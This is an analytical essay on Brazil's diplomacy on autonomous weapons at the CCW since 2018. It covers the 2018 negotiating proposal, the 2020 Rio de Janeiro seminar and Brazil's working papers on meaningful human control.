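# Brazil's diplomacy on autonomous weapons since 2018

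## The Geneva talks and the 2018 proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Since 2018 Brazil has argued for a treaty that would keep such weapons under human control. It has made much of this argument in Geneva, among the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UN documents usually call the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners call them "killer robots". Dustin Lewis pointed out in *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States’ Views* (2020) that no treaty on armed conflict defines any of these terms.

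Some weapons already in service come close to the description. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes an anti-tank artillery system whose crew chooses only the target area. The warhead releases two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that scan a circle 200 metres across. Each munition strikes a target if it finds one and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call off the munitions after their release. The system had been in use for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

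The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon or problem, and states can add more. In 1995 they added one that banned blinding lasers pre-emptively, which is why supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite that protocol. The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision by objecting.

CCW member states held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, which first met in November 2017. The GGE makes recommendations, and the annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties (the states that have joined the CCW) decides what the group may do next. A proposal therefore needs consensus in both bodies.

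Much of the argument concerns three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war. Distinction means that attackers may target only fighters and military objects, never civilians. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precaution means taking every feasible step to spare civilians, such as checking the target and calling off the strike if the facts turn out to be different. People have to apply these rules to a particular situation, but a weapon that selects its target some time after launch may encounter a situation that nobody considered.

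### Brazil before 2018

Brazil spoke about autonomous weapons in May 2013, when the UN Human Rights Council held the first debate on them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions, Brazil was concerned then that war would become trivial if it caused fewer casualties, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for killings by these weapons. Brazilian ambassador Pedro Motta Pinto Coelho chaired the session on ethical and sociological issues at the first Geneva meeting in 2014. Brazil also supported creating the GGE.

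In April 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wrote to Brazil's foreign minister that the country had paid no CCW dues since 2010 and owed $238,906, or 42% of all arrears. The letter also urged Brazil to join the nineteen states that wanted a ban. The CCW's president cancelled what should have been the GGE's first session for lack of money. Brazil paid later that year, and the group met in November. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), which Mary Wareham wrote for the campaign she coordinated, put Brazil's share of the debt at the "vast majority". This is hard to reconcile with the 42% in her own letter unless other states had paid in between.

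At the November session Brazil went further than it had before. Its delegation said there was now "enough critical mass" to develop "a new legally binding instrument". Brazil also resisted attempts to limit the talks to future technologies or to "lethal" systems. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, Brazil answered the second by saying that humanitarian law also covers the destruction of civilian structures.

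### The two papers of August 2018

Brazil submitted two working papers at the GGE's session of 27 to 31 August 2018: *Areas of Convergence on LAWS*, which it submitted alone, and a proposal with Austria and Chile for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists them as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.5 and WP.7, respectively. The session's official report numbers them WP.12 and WP.14 in a different series, in which WP.7 is a position paper by China.

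According to the United Nations, delegations generally treated human control as the core concept of the talks. They affirmed that humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons and that people cannot transfer accountability to machines, but they did not agree on what action to take.

In April, Austria and other states suggested that the CCW agree on a negotiating mandate at its annual Meeting in November, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile jointly proposed the wording, a single sentence for the Meeting to adopt.

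In the proposal's first part, the Meeting "decides to establish an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts", which in UN usage means a group open to every member. The group's job would be "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument". This was the main break with existing practice, since the GGE's mandate until then was to discuss options "without prejudging policy outcomes". The instrument's purpose would be "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions" in lethal autonomous weapons systems, namely selecting and attacking targets. A drone that navigates by itself but leaves those two steps to a person would satisfy the requirement.

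The sentence did not define meaningful human control. The GGE's chair was then keeping a list of rival terms, which included qualifiers such as "substantive", "appropriate" and "minimum indispensable extent of", and nouns such as "control", "supervision" and "judgment". Brazil made its own attempts at a definition from 2020 on. The sentence also did not use the words "ban" or "prohibition", and it set no deadline or number of meeting days. Human Rights Watch (2018), in a statement to the session, wanted at least four weeks of negotiation in 2019 so that states could finish within the year.

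### Is a duty of control a ban?

A ban and a positive duty are formally different instruments. A ban forbids states to make, own or use a class of weapons, which negotiators must first define. A positive duty requires states to keep people in control of whatever weapons they use, so negotiators have to agree on what counts as control. Under such a duty, the same weapon might be lawful in one operation and unlawful in another, depending on how its operators use it.

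Human Rights Watch told the August session that a requirement of meaningful human control is "effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack such control". If every weapon must be under such control when it selects and attacks targets, a weapon that nobody can control in that way can never lawfully attack anything. In a March 2018 briefing, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) described the weapons it wanted banned as those that identify, select and use force against targets "without meaningful human control". Banning those weapons would leave exactly the weapons that the requirement allows.

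The argument seems right for the use of weapons, but it is weaker for what comes before use. A state could accept a duty to control its weapons in battle and still develop and stockpile systems that would breach it. China's position leaves this gap, since it supports a ban on use but not on development or production. Human Rights Watch evidently saw the problem, because it ended its statement by calling for both an instrument that ensures control and a prohibition on developing, producing and using weapons without such control.

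The argument also depends on what counts as control. Human Rights Watch describes Dutch policy as requiring meaningful human control only in the programming phase, not over the selection and attack of targets. Australia, in a 2019 working paper that Reaching Critical Will summarised, seemed to count design, testing, training and rules of engagement as sufficient. On these readings the anti-tank munition easily meets the requirement, and so might much of what the campaign wants to outlaw. India worried that the concept of meaningful human control could end up legitimising the weapons. The Austrian, Brazilian and Chilean text offers some protection against this because it ties control to the critical functions, where Dutch policy does not require it. How much protection it offers would have depended on how negotiators defined control.

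The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not treat the distinction between supporting new law and supporting a ban as important when it classified states. Its May 2017 list of nineteen supporters of a ban did not include Brazil. Its November 2018 list, *Country Views on Killer Robots*, has twenty-eight and counts Brazil as a supporter from 13 November 2017, the day of its speech to the GGE. In the passages that Wareham and Human Rights Watch quote from that speech, Brazil calls for a binding instrument and predicts that some systems "will prove to be incompatible" with international law, but does not explicitly ask for a ban. The passages show firm support for new law, but they show support for a ban only if the two are treated as equivalent.

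The campaign also listed Austria and Chile as wanting a ban, but the three governments' proposal did not use the word "ban", probably because other states could more easily support a duty of human control. Liechtenstein said in October 2018 that it wanted regulation to "legally ensure a human component" in these weapons' decisions, and in March 2019 Luxembourg called for a binding instrument with a positive obligation to maintain human control. Neither is among the thirty states that Human Rights Watch counted as calling for a ban in 2020.

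### A declaration, or nothing new

France and Germany agreed with Brazil that people must stay in control but disagreed about the treaty. In 2017 they had proposed a non-binding political declaration in which states would affirm that humans should make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct and some way of reviewing new technology could follow, also not legally binding. The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland backed the idea that year. Some delegations doubted that non-binding rules would be adequate for such weapons and accepted a declaration only as an interim step, perhaps towards a new CCW protocol.

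Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in September 2018, within weeks of the session, but German officials in Geneva declined to support treaty negotiations. The campaign listed Germany and France among about a dozen states opposed to a new treaty. Germany proposed a compromise on the mandate, under which the GGE would keep meeting and focus on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document".

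A smaller group wanted neither a treaty nor a declaration. Ray Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, a report on the August session, named Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States. These states mixed two arguments, one of which was that action was premature. South Korea had called a binding instrument premature in April, and Russia told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October that the whole issue was "extremely premature and speculative". This argument has some merit, since states could not agree on what they would be regulating. Yet the blinding-laser protocol shows that CCW states can regulate a weapon before it is used, and most definitions of an autonomous weapon fit at least some systems that armies already have. States that objected to a treaty could reply that those systems were not LAWS, and several delegations did want to leave existing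 weapons out of the discussion.

The other argument was that a treaty was unnecessary. The United States considered existing humanitarian law adequate, and Russia held that it already fully covers highly autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch responded by citing the Martens clause, a provision in the Geneva Conventions and the CCW's preamble under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still apply where no specific rule exists. The organization treated the many government statements in favour of human control as evidence of what the public conscience requires. This legal argument is disputable because several of those governments did not want a new rule.

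Some of the five also thought the weapons might have benefits. Israel suggested that they "might ensure better compliance with the laws of armed conflict" than human soldiers. One example presented to the GGE was an underwater vessel, then in development, that would compare sonar readings with a ship registry and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian ship. This is a stronger argument against banning autonomy than against requiring human control, because an operator could use the same sonar and registry and still make the final decision. Human control is harder to require for defences against incoming rockets and mortar rounds, because a person may be too slow to approve each shot, although the system that delegations discussed allowed an operator to intervene.

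### How consensus stopped the proposal

According to Acheson and the campaign, a majority of the states present in August wanted to start treaty negotiations in 2019, but the GGE adopts its report by consensus. ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation with observers in the room, recorded that the final meeting ran eight hours over, until 1:10 a.m. on Saturday, 1 September. The five states refused anything beyond a mandate to keep discussing, so both the treaty proposal and the French and German proposal for a declaration failed. The GGE could agree only to recommend ten more days of meetings in 2019 on the existing terms.

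Brazil used the same consensus rule that night. With Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico, it refused to accept any mention of the weapons' "benefits" in a set of guiding principles that delegates were negotiating at short notice. The word was left out, apparently replaced by a milder line that states should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with humanitarian law. Brazil could use consensus to keep wording out of a document, but not to get a negotiation started.

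The proposal had a second chance at the annual Meeting of 21 to 23 November, where it would have taken effect. Russia blocked the start of negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), and Israel, South Korea and the United States also said they would not support them. Russia also got the talks shortened, from ten days to seven according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Even renewing the talks requires every state's agreement, so a government can make its consent depend on a shorter programme.

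### The principles and mandate of 2019

The 2019 sessions, in March and August, went much the same way, and in August Russia and the United States again called treaty negotiations premature. But states added a principle on human-machine interaction to the ten "possible guiding principles" of the year before, and the annual Meeting adopted all eleven in November 2019.

The principles are not binding. Under them, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, states must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and measures on the weapons should not hamper peaceful technology. Two principles come closest to addressing Brazil's concern, but neither fully does. The first is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, which is a weaker requirement than control. Italy had argued in April 2018 that there is no accountability gap as long as a weapon's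 effects can be ascribed to the operators who decided to field and activate it. That condition would be met even by a weapon they could no longer influence. The second is the new principle, under which human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. This interaction "may take various forms" and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. That wording is compatible with the Dutch and Australian views of control and largely with Russia's, though Russia argued that same month that "human control" was a subjective and irrelevant notion.

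The November Meeting also gave the GGE four weeks of sessions over 2020 and 2021 to discuss developing "a normative and operational framework", with the aim of producing results by the CCW's review conference in December 2021. Governments could take the phrase to mean a treaty, a political declaration or, if they thought existing law sufficient, guidance on applying it. It left out "negotiate" and "legally-binding", the terms that had given the 2018 proposal its force. Unlike the earlier mandate, however, the new one committed states to working towards a product of some kind, and Brazil took up what that product should contain at a seminar in Rio de Janeiro in February 2020.

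## The Rio de Janeiro seminar of February 2020

Brazil's foreign ministry held the seminar on 20 February 2020 at the Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro, together with the college and the Alexandre de Gusmão Foundation (FUNAG), a public foundation linked to the ministry. In August 2019 the foundation and the college had held a symposium there on autonomous weapons for companies and academics. The 2020 seminar was aimed at participants in the Geneva talks. According to the proceedings, FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, it was meant to let them exchange views informally before the GGE's sessions of 2020 and 2021.

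Officials from the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany and Austria spoke, and a Chilean diplomat moderated one of the three panels. The other speakers came from the Red Cross, UN and private research institutes, the campaign for a ban, Brazilian universities and Brazil's defence industry. Of the five governments that had refused anything beyond more discussion in August 2018, Russia and the United States had speakers on the programme, but Australia, Israel and South Korea did not. Human Rights Watch called the seminar one of the first multilateral meetings on the subject that a government had organised outside the UN.

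The Rio seminar was the first in a series. Germany held the next meeting on 1 and 2 April, online because of the pandemic, and more than 300 people from 70 countries registered, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum* (2020). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Global meeting in Buenos Aires* noted that Japan had announced a regional meeting for December 2020 and Austria had announced one in Vienna for February 2021.

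### Candeas's case for acting early

Ambassador Alessandro Candeas, who directed the foreign ministry's defence department, opened by saying that governments had regulated nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and landmines only after armies had used them. Autonomous weapons had not yet reached a battlefield, he said, so this time states could write the rules while the weapons were still in development.

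He concluded that a wait-and-see policy would fail because these systems learn and reprogram themselves. Humans might lose control of them in combat, and by the time governments saw the problem, it would be too late to prevent it. He also doubted that deterrence, verification, non-proliferation or bans would work on these weapons as they had on others.

Candeas said the purpose was "not to rule out autonomous weapons" but to apply the law on conduct in war, which leaves states free to use force and to seek a strategic advantage. He said predictable rules are useful to commanders too. But distinction, proportionality and precaution require conscience and judgment, which he thought no programmer could reduce to "if-then" instructions, so a person had to control the selection and attack of targets. He said existing rules were too vague to guarantee this, and Brazil therefore wanted a binding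 protocol with a positive duty of meaningful human control, along with political declarations and corporate codes of conduct. He predicted that if states had agreed on nothing by the end of the decade, technology would have made the debate irrelevant.

The weakest premise in Candeas's argument for acting early is that nobody had used the weapons yet. Admiral Alvaro Monteiro of the Brazilian Navy had just told the same audience that their deployment was already a reality "in some specific cases", and a Pentagon lawyer later mentioned missile defences that had been in service for decades. Candeas seems to have had self-learning weapons in mind, a much smaller group than autonomous weapons in general. His argument holds for them, but rules for other autonomous weapons are already late.

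His remark about not ruling the weapons out also does not fit well with Brazil's inclusion on the lists of states that want a ban. It is more consistent with the wording of the 2018 proposal.

### The chair's plan

Janis Karklins, the Latvian ambassador who chaired the GGE in 2020, told the seminar that he was "not a magician" and could not make countries change their positions. He proposed that the GGE's 2020 report be a short procedural one, with a draft of the 2021 final report as an annex. The draft would contain what states had already agreed on and placeholders for the rest, so that no work would be wasted between the two years.

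Karklins wanted to ask each state for a commentary on how it put the eleven guiding principles into practice at home. He took the idea from the UN's human rights treaty bodies, which write commentaries on the treaties they monitor. Any common elements in the national commentaries might point to a framework. The analogy is loose, because a treaty body interprets binding obligations for all parties, whereas here each government would interpret non-binding principles for itself. Still, a government could contribute without first conceding anything about whether there should be a treaty.

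Karklins also wanted to keep autonomous weapons on the agenda whatever happened in 2021. He recalled that a CCW expert group on cluster munitions had ended without result and that the convention's members had not discussed those weapons since.

### What would people control?

Merel Ekelhof of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research thought that delegations discussing human control were often answering different questions. She distinguished between what the control is for, what people should control, and who should exercise it. States disagreed about whether the purpose of control was only to secure compliance with existing law or to meet a higher ethical standard. On who should exercise control, she warned against looking only at the operator, because armed forces spread control over many people and stages of planning.

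Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, concentrated on the second. Their chapter for FUNAG describes a weapon that strikes whatever matches its "target profile", a pattern of sensor data representing the intended target. An anti-vehicle mine's profile may be any weight over 150 kilograms, for example, which many civilian vehicles also match. The commander does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where, and knows less the longer it searches and the larger the area. Minor's slides compared an artillery shell whose two submunitions search about 32,000 square metres with a bomb whose forty submunitions cover at least 61,000. Both search only briefly, but a single decision to fire can lead to two strikes with the shell and forty with the bomb.

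Anja Dahlmann, a German researcher, pointed out that autonomy can move the last human decision to an early stage of an operation, so that the judgment about civilian harm is out of date when the weapon strikes. She did not think one level of control could suit every weapon and setting, and recommended general requirements that states would specify case by case. Yokoyama Daiki of Japan's foreign ministry supported meaningful human control and noted that human involvement at the development stage might not be enough. Amanda Wall of the US State Department objected to the term "human control".

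Geber Ramalho, a Brazilian computer scientist, explained why control might shrink as the technology improves. Artificial intelligence adds a layer on top of ordinary programming. In this layer, the programmer sets goals and rules, or only gives examples, and the machine works out the rest. This makes programming easier but gives the programmer less control over what the machine does. Ramalho also argued that law is only one way to regulate such systems, alongside social norms, markets and the systems' own design.

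### Is there a need for a new protocol?

All five speakers on the second panel accepted that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They disagreed about whether that settles much.

Konstantin Vorontsov of Russia's foreign ministry argued that existing international law was sufficient to deal with autonomous weapons. He relied on the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that prohibits indiscriminate attacks, requires precautions to protect civilians and, in Article 36, obliges members to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. He therefore thought states should join the treaty and withdraw their reservations to it. He rejected a new binding instrument and a moratorium, and thought even a code of conduct premature, because there were no finished weapons to examine and no agreed definition. He also thought early restrictions might harm civilian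 robotics and artificial intelligence.

Vorontsov warned that without a common definition, each state would interpret the weapons and the guiding principles in its own way, with unpredictable consequences. This warning also counts against his own position, because states can differ in the same way over what distinction or proportionality requires of someone who launches an autonomous weapon, and he proposed no way to reconcile their interpretations.

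Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described how autonomous weapons might break the rules on targeting. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge may meet this test one day but not the next, so a commander cannot lawfully declare all bridges targets in advance. A weapon that attacks any bridge matching its profile could therefore break the law unless a person assesses that particular bridge. The rule of precaution can also require calling off a strike, which is difficult if nobody is supervising the weapon.

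Lawand inferred from this that an autonomous weapon that is unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space is already illegal. But she could not infer how much supervision is enough, how predictable the weapon must be, or how long and over what area it may search. She added that it was "far from a given" that everyone shared the ICRC's reading. The ICRC therefore wanted internationally agreed limits, though Lawand did not insist that they be set out in a protocol.

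Thomas Hajnoczi, Austria's disarmament director, went further, arguing that weapons without meaningful human control over their critical functions would be fundamentally incompatible with international law. He thought states should still negotiate a rule against them because states have no common standard for deciding what is illegal. Under Article 36, each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and applies its own understanding of the law, so two governments could review the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. States had faced a similar problem with blinding lasers and solved it with a protocol. Hajnoczi thought that anyone who wanted to keep autonomous weapons in the CCW should logically support the negotiations that Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed.

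This seems the best reply to Vorontsov because it accepts that the existing law is sound but still shows what a new text would add. Even Karl Chang, a US Department of Defense lawyer who favoured weapon reviews, told the seminar that such reviews were not a solution on their own.

Michael Biontino, an adviser to the German foreign office, considered the question more political than legal and asked what a framework would have to contain. The CCW's protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war apply essentially to land. Rules on autonomous weapons would also need to cover air, sea, cyberspace and possibly outer space, where conditions are very different. He thought it was practically impossible for a machine to identify lawful targets and weigh the harm to civilians in a crowded place on land. In air-to-air or naval combat, where fewer civilians are nearby, it could perhaps work from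 a database of known targets. The same obligation might therefore be too weak in a city and needlessly strict under water.

Biontino also argued that guidelines or a code of conduct would need only a general understanding of the weapons, while a verifiable prohibition would need a precise definition. He suggested starting with guidelines or a code and working on definitions and verification in parallel, which in practice puts the German preference for a declaration first. Yet he also gave two reasons to think that a treaty need not wait for a technical definition. First, the Chemical Weapons Convention covers all toxic chemicals except those for permitted purposes, which avoids a list of forbidden substances. Second, he favoured defining autonomous weapons by a threshold of human judgment, so that the agreement would cover any weapon that falls below it. The 2018 proposal could have worked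 in much the same way.

Bonnie Docherty, who teaches at Harvard Law School and works for Human Rights Watch, brought the most complete design. In her chapter for FUNAG she argues that the authors of the existing rules wrote them for people and could not have foreseen fully autonomous machines. Her treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and attacks targets on the basis of sensor data, and it would have three layers:

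- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force;
- bans on developing, producing or using weapons that always operate without such control, and on weapons that identify people by data such as weight, heat or sound;
- positive duties to ensure control over all other weapons within the treaty's scope.

The second layer fills the 2018 text's gap on development. The bans would also cover weapons that attack people based on sensor data, even if an operator kept some control over them, because Docherty considered such killing an affront to human dignity. This goes well beyond what Austria, Brazil and Chile had asked for.

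Docherty was also ready to leave the CCW, since some states had used its consensus rule to block progress. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate independently, as others had done for landmines and cluster munitions, or go through the UN General Assembly, as with the Arms Trade Treaty. Docherty thus saw the cluster munitions case, which Karklins remembered as a failure of the CCW, as a model for what to do next. She expected a treaty to create a stigma that would influence even states that did not join.

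Candeas's deadline gives her argument some force, since a forum bound by consensus may not reach agreement in time if only a decade remains. But Russia and the United States both praised the CCW as the place for the subject and would probably stay out of a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Stigma might not restrain them much, especially if the weapons prove as useful as the military panel suggested.

### The military panel

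FUNAG published an example from Chang that complicates any list of forbidden weapons. A missile can recognise and attack enemy tanks. If an operator selects a particular tank and fires the missile at it, the US military classifies the weapon as semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and attack the tanks it finds there, the weapon is autonomous. Chang asked whether people who worry about autonomous weapons are worried about a type of weapon or a way of using it.

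He meant this as a reason for caution about arms control, and it is an argument against banning a class of hardware. It is a much weaker argument against Brazil's proposal, since a duty of control could permit the first shot and restrict the second. But it makes compliance hard to check, because an inspector who examined the missile would learn little about how its owner meant to fire it.

Chang also took up the opening session's point that autonomous weapons differ from those that states have regulated before. Candeas had used it to argue for new law, but Chang concluded that traditional disarmament might not work, because the components are ordinary computers, software and sensors and the military benefits could be very large. He wanted the GGE to clarify existing law and collect good practice on human-machine interaction, weapon reviews and risk assessment. Both conclusions also depend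 on a judgment about whether states can be persuaded to accept limits on such useful weapons.

Chen Yongcan, China's deputy consul general, gave a statement closer to Brazil's position than to Russia's. China considered it "debatable" whether existing humanitarian law was adequate, and supported a short, legally binding protocol modeled on the one on blinding lasers. But states would first have to agree on a definition of the weapons, which they had failed to do for six years, and the protocol would "restrict and normalize" their use, with no mention of development or production. China also objected to rules that would keep developing countries from new technology in the name of non-proliferation. Human Rights Watch wrote in August 2020 that China had not explicitly repeated its 2018 call for a ban treaty. This is accurate about a ban, but omits China's support in Rio for a protocol.

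Moa Peldán Carlsson of SIPRI warned that autonomous conventional weapons and sensors might make nuclear forces easier to find and attack, a danger the CCW does not normally discuss. A nuclear power might put its own weapons on higher alert if it merely believed that a rival had this capability.

### Who holds the switch?

The Brazilian defence industry worried instead about what a country actually gets when it buys an autonomous weapon from abroad. Roberto Gallo, who headed the industry's association and the security company Kryptus, raised this concern in a chapter he wrote with Thiago Carneiro, the head of the foreign ministry's division for defence products.

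A "kill switch" disables a system, as when the owner of a stolen phone erases it remotely. A supplier could hide one in a single electronic component, and a very short signal could trigger it. Gallo and Carneiro cited the Falklands War of 1982, in which Argentina managed to fire French Exocet missiles at the British fleet even though, by their account, France had withheld the launch codes. They supposed that with today's automation, the aircraft carrying the missiles would not even take off.

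A "switch to kill" is worse than a switch that only disables a weapon. Whoever can secretly disable a weapon might also be able to detonate it in storage or change its targets so that it attacks its owner's forces. Autonomous weapons are especially vulnerable because they choose targets and fire without human approval. The supplier's government has a motive to demand such a switch, and a rival government has a motive to insert one secretly through the supply chain.

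The evidence for this is indirect. Gallo and Carneiro cited American interference with exported electronics and figures suggesting that about half of the Pentagon's suppliers had experienced supply-chain problems by 2015, but they gave no example of an autonomous weapon with a hidden switch. Gallo's association and company also stood to gain from the proposed remedies, which included a stronger national arms industry, a state system for checking supply chains and a new secretariat for defence products. The risk is still plausible, and the Pentagon was paying for a programme to detect tampered components.

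A country that buys such technology cannot count on the weapon in a conflict with the seller or the seller's allies. It may also be unable to carry out a serious legal review, which would require access to software and components that the seller wants to keep secret. And it could promise meaningful human control in good faith while a foreign government held the more important controls. Supervision does not fully solve this, because an intruder could get in through the radio link that an operator uses to call off an attack.

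The chapter therefore gives Brazil reasons both to want international rules and to build autonomous weapons of its own. This may help to explain why Candeas, whose ministry employed one of the chapter's two authors, was careful to say that Brazil did not want to rule out such weapons.

### What came of the seminar

The participants adopted no declaration or other negotiated text. The seminar's record consists of videos and the book, which is not a transcript. FUNAG asked the speakers to send in their texts afterwards, and some revised them. Lawand's chapter, for example, cites a report from June 2020. Chang removed his references to other speakers to comply with the Chatham House rule, which forbids revealing who said what at a meeting, although FUNAG had broadcast the seminar live. The book is a good guide to the positions speakers wanted on record, but is less useful for studying how they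 answered each other. It also has no chapter by Vice-Admiral Alfredo Muradas, the navy's director of weapons systems, whom the programme listed as the last speaker.

Human Rights Watch reported "widespread recognition" in Rio that states should focus their collective work on human control. That is a fair description of the topic. Vorontsov called human control "fundamental", although Russia had dismissed the notion as subjective and irrelevant the year before, and Chen said that no party wanted weapons completely outside it. But Vorontsov then spoke of the responsibility of whoever programs the system or orders its use, which is a weaker requirement than control. The two American speakers preferred to discuss human-machine interaction. Human Rights Watch (2021) later found that CCW states at the 2020 session in Geneva "largely agreed" on preserving human control. In both cases, agreement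 that people should keep control does not settle how much, at what stage, or whether a treaty should require it.

The seminar's influence is easiest to trace in Brazil's own position. In its August 2020 reply to Karklins's request for commentaries, Brazil cited the Rio discussions for the idea that corporate codes, market rules and system design could supplement a treaty. It also took up Ramalho's point that each added layer of abstraction leaves people with less control.

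## Brazil's working papers and its chairmanship, 2020 to 2023

In August 2020 Brazil answered Karklins's request for commentaries with two working papers, which FUNAG reprinted at the front of the seminar book. *Operationalizing the Guiding Principles* (WP.3) proposed a route to a treaty, and *LAWS and Human Control* (WP.4) offered definitions that the treaty's drafters could use.

### Four paths to a protocol

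WP.3 has four "paths", or programmes of work:

- States would share their national rules on autonomous weapons, such as rules of engagement, chains of command and requirements for buying weapons, and help each other with legal reviews.
- A network of legal experts, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research as its hub, would look for gaps in the law and report to the GGE.
- Governments, companies, scientists and military experts would hold conferences on turning humanitarian law into certification requirements and benchmarks for engineers.
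- Officials from foreign and science ministries would form another network, to exchange doctrines and discuss verification and how to keep the weapons from terrorist groups.

The paths were meant to lead to a new CCW protocol with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control and specific duties for the critical functions. The protocol could also ban the production and use of certain categories of weapons, which Brazil did not name, and provide for verification and enforcement. Regular review meetings could update it as the technology changed. The one-sentence proposal of 2018 had contained only the duty of control.

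A government that opposed a treaty, such as the United States, could have joined in much of this, but the plan would not have obliged it to move from exchanging practices to negotiating. Brazil also wrote that the speed of the technology "does not allow for the luxury of long years hesitating", yet it described the protocol as the outcome of the four paths, which would take years. It did not make clear whether negotiations could start before the other work was finished.

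### Two definitions

In WP.4 Brazil endorsed a short definition from the Red Cross and SIPRI, under which an autonomous weapon is one that "once activated can select and attack targets without human intervention". This is almost the same as the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has been widely used in the international debate.

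Brazil then proposed an addition "for a more comprehensive definition". The addition describes an "intelligent weapon system" that needs no human input after activation and recognises patterns in combat. The system also learns to operate and make its own decisions about identifying, tracking and engaging targets, using databases, its experience and its own calculations.

The two definitions give different results for an air-defence gun that follows fixed rules. Its radar detects an object, its computer compares the object's speed and course with set values, and the gun fires if they match. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, nobody approves each shot, so the gun meets the short definition. It probably fails the longer one because it doesn't learn from experience. A weapon that roams an area for hours and uses experience to adjust how it recognises vehicles meets both.

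Brazil's addition therefore narrows the definition, and the effect would extend well beyond air defence. A roaming munition with a fixed target profile does not learn either, so the longer definition would also exclude many of the weapons that Minor and Moyes had warned about in Rio. A state could cite this definition to argue that a treaty should not cover its existing weapons. Brazil also did not specify when the learning has to happen, so it is unclear whether the definition covers a weapon that engineers train with machine learning and then freeze before deployment.

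Brazil probably meant the addition to describe the self-learning weapons that Candeas had warned about in Rio. WP.4 also said that artificial intelligence widens the "cognitive distance" between the decision to activate a weapon and the consequences of the attack. The paper later asked for flexibility for missile defences. Fixed-rule systems would not need that flexibility if they did not count as autonomous weapons. Drafters could avoid the problem by using the short definition for the treaty's scope and treating learning as a reason for stricter rules.

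### The dispute over "control"

Amanda Wall of the US State Department had given three reasons in Rio for rejecting the term "human control". First, she said that nobody agreed on its meaning, and that the GGE had heard almost as many descriptions of it as there were delegations in the room. Second, it did not suit the variety of weapons, because armed forces control each system differently and earlier rules on weapons had set no general standard of control. Third, she thought control was only one way to achieve the actual goal, which was that people use weapons lawfully.

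Wall supported the last point with a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the machine does what the pilot wants. Conversely, an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends doing so has control but exercises no judgment.

Wall therefore preferred to ask whether a weapon carries out the intent of its commanders and operators. Armed forces could help ensure this by confining a weapon to a set area, testing it under realistic conditions, training its users and giving them a clear interface. She hoped her audience would notice that these measures sounded much like those for meaningful human control, and she thought the two sides had more in common than they realised.

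Brazil replied in WP.4 that judgment and intent are subjective, whereas control is objective. It used "control" to mean the interface between operator and weapon and the weapon's modes of operation: off, stand-by, manual, semi-automatic and automatic. An outsider can check, for instance, whether the operator can stop an attack. Brazil suggested that a weapon might require a supervisor's password before it switches from semi-automatic to fully autonomous operation. It also argued that good intent is not enough, because the weapon may do something its commander never intended.

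The reply works well as an argument about evidence. After an unlawful strike, an investigator could find out from the weapon's records who entered the password and whether anyone tried to abort, but a commander's intent is much harder to establish.

The reply explains less well how much control is enough. A password identifies the person who authorised autonomous operation, but it gives that person no influence over the targets the weapon then selects. Wall's button-pusher could also pass Brazil's checks, since the interface works and a person is operating it. Explaining why this control is not meaningful requires asking whether the operator understood the target and thought about the decision, which is a question about judgment. Brazil partly accepted this, calling control and judgment "necessarily interlinked". In a working paper published by the United Nations (2025), it supported the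 phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Wall's aircraft example also has a weakness. Pilots always want to avoid the ground, so engineers can build that intention into the machine in advance, but whether a target is lawful can change, as Lawand's bridge example showed. Wall herself said that an attack on an authorised target may become "unintended" if circumstances change before the weapon strikes. Somebody then has to notice the change and call off the attack, which is close to what Brazil meant by control.

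### More autonomy in defence than in attack

Brazil wanted the degree of human control to depend on the situation. WP.4 would let defensive weapons perform some critical functions on their own, because a missile attack leaves little time to respond and a delay could kill the soldiers and civilians under attack. For attacks, especially in populated areas, Brazil wanted more human control and only limited autonomy, since an attacker can usually choose when to strike and so has more time to check the target.

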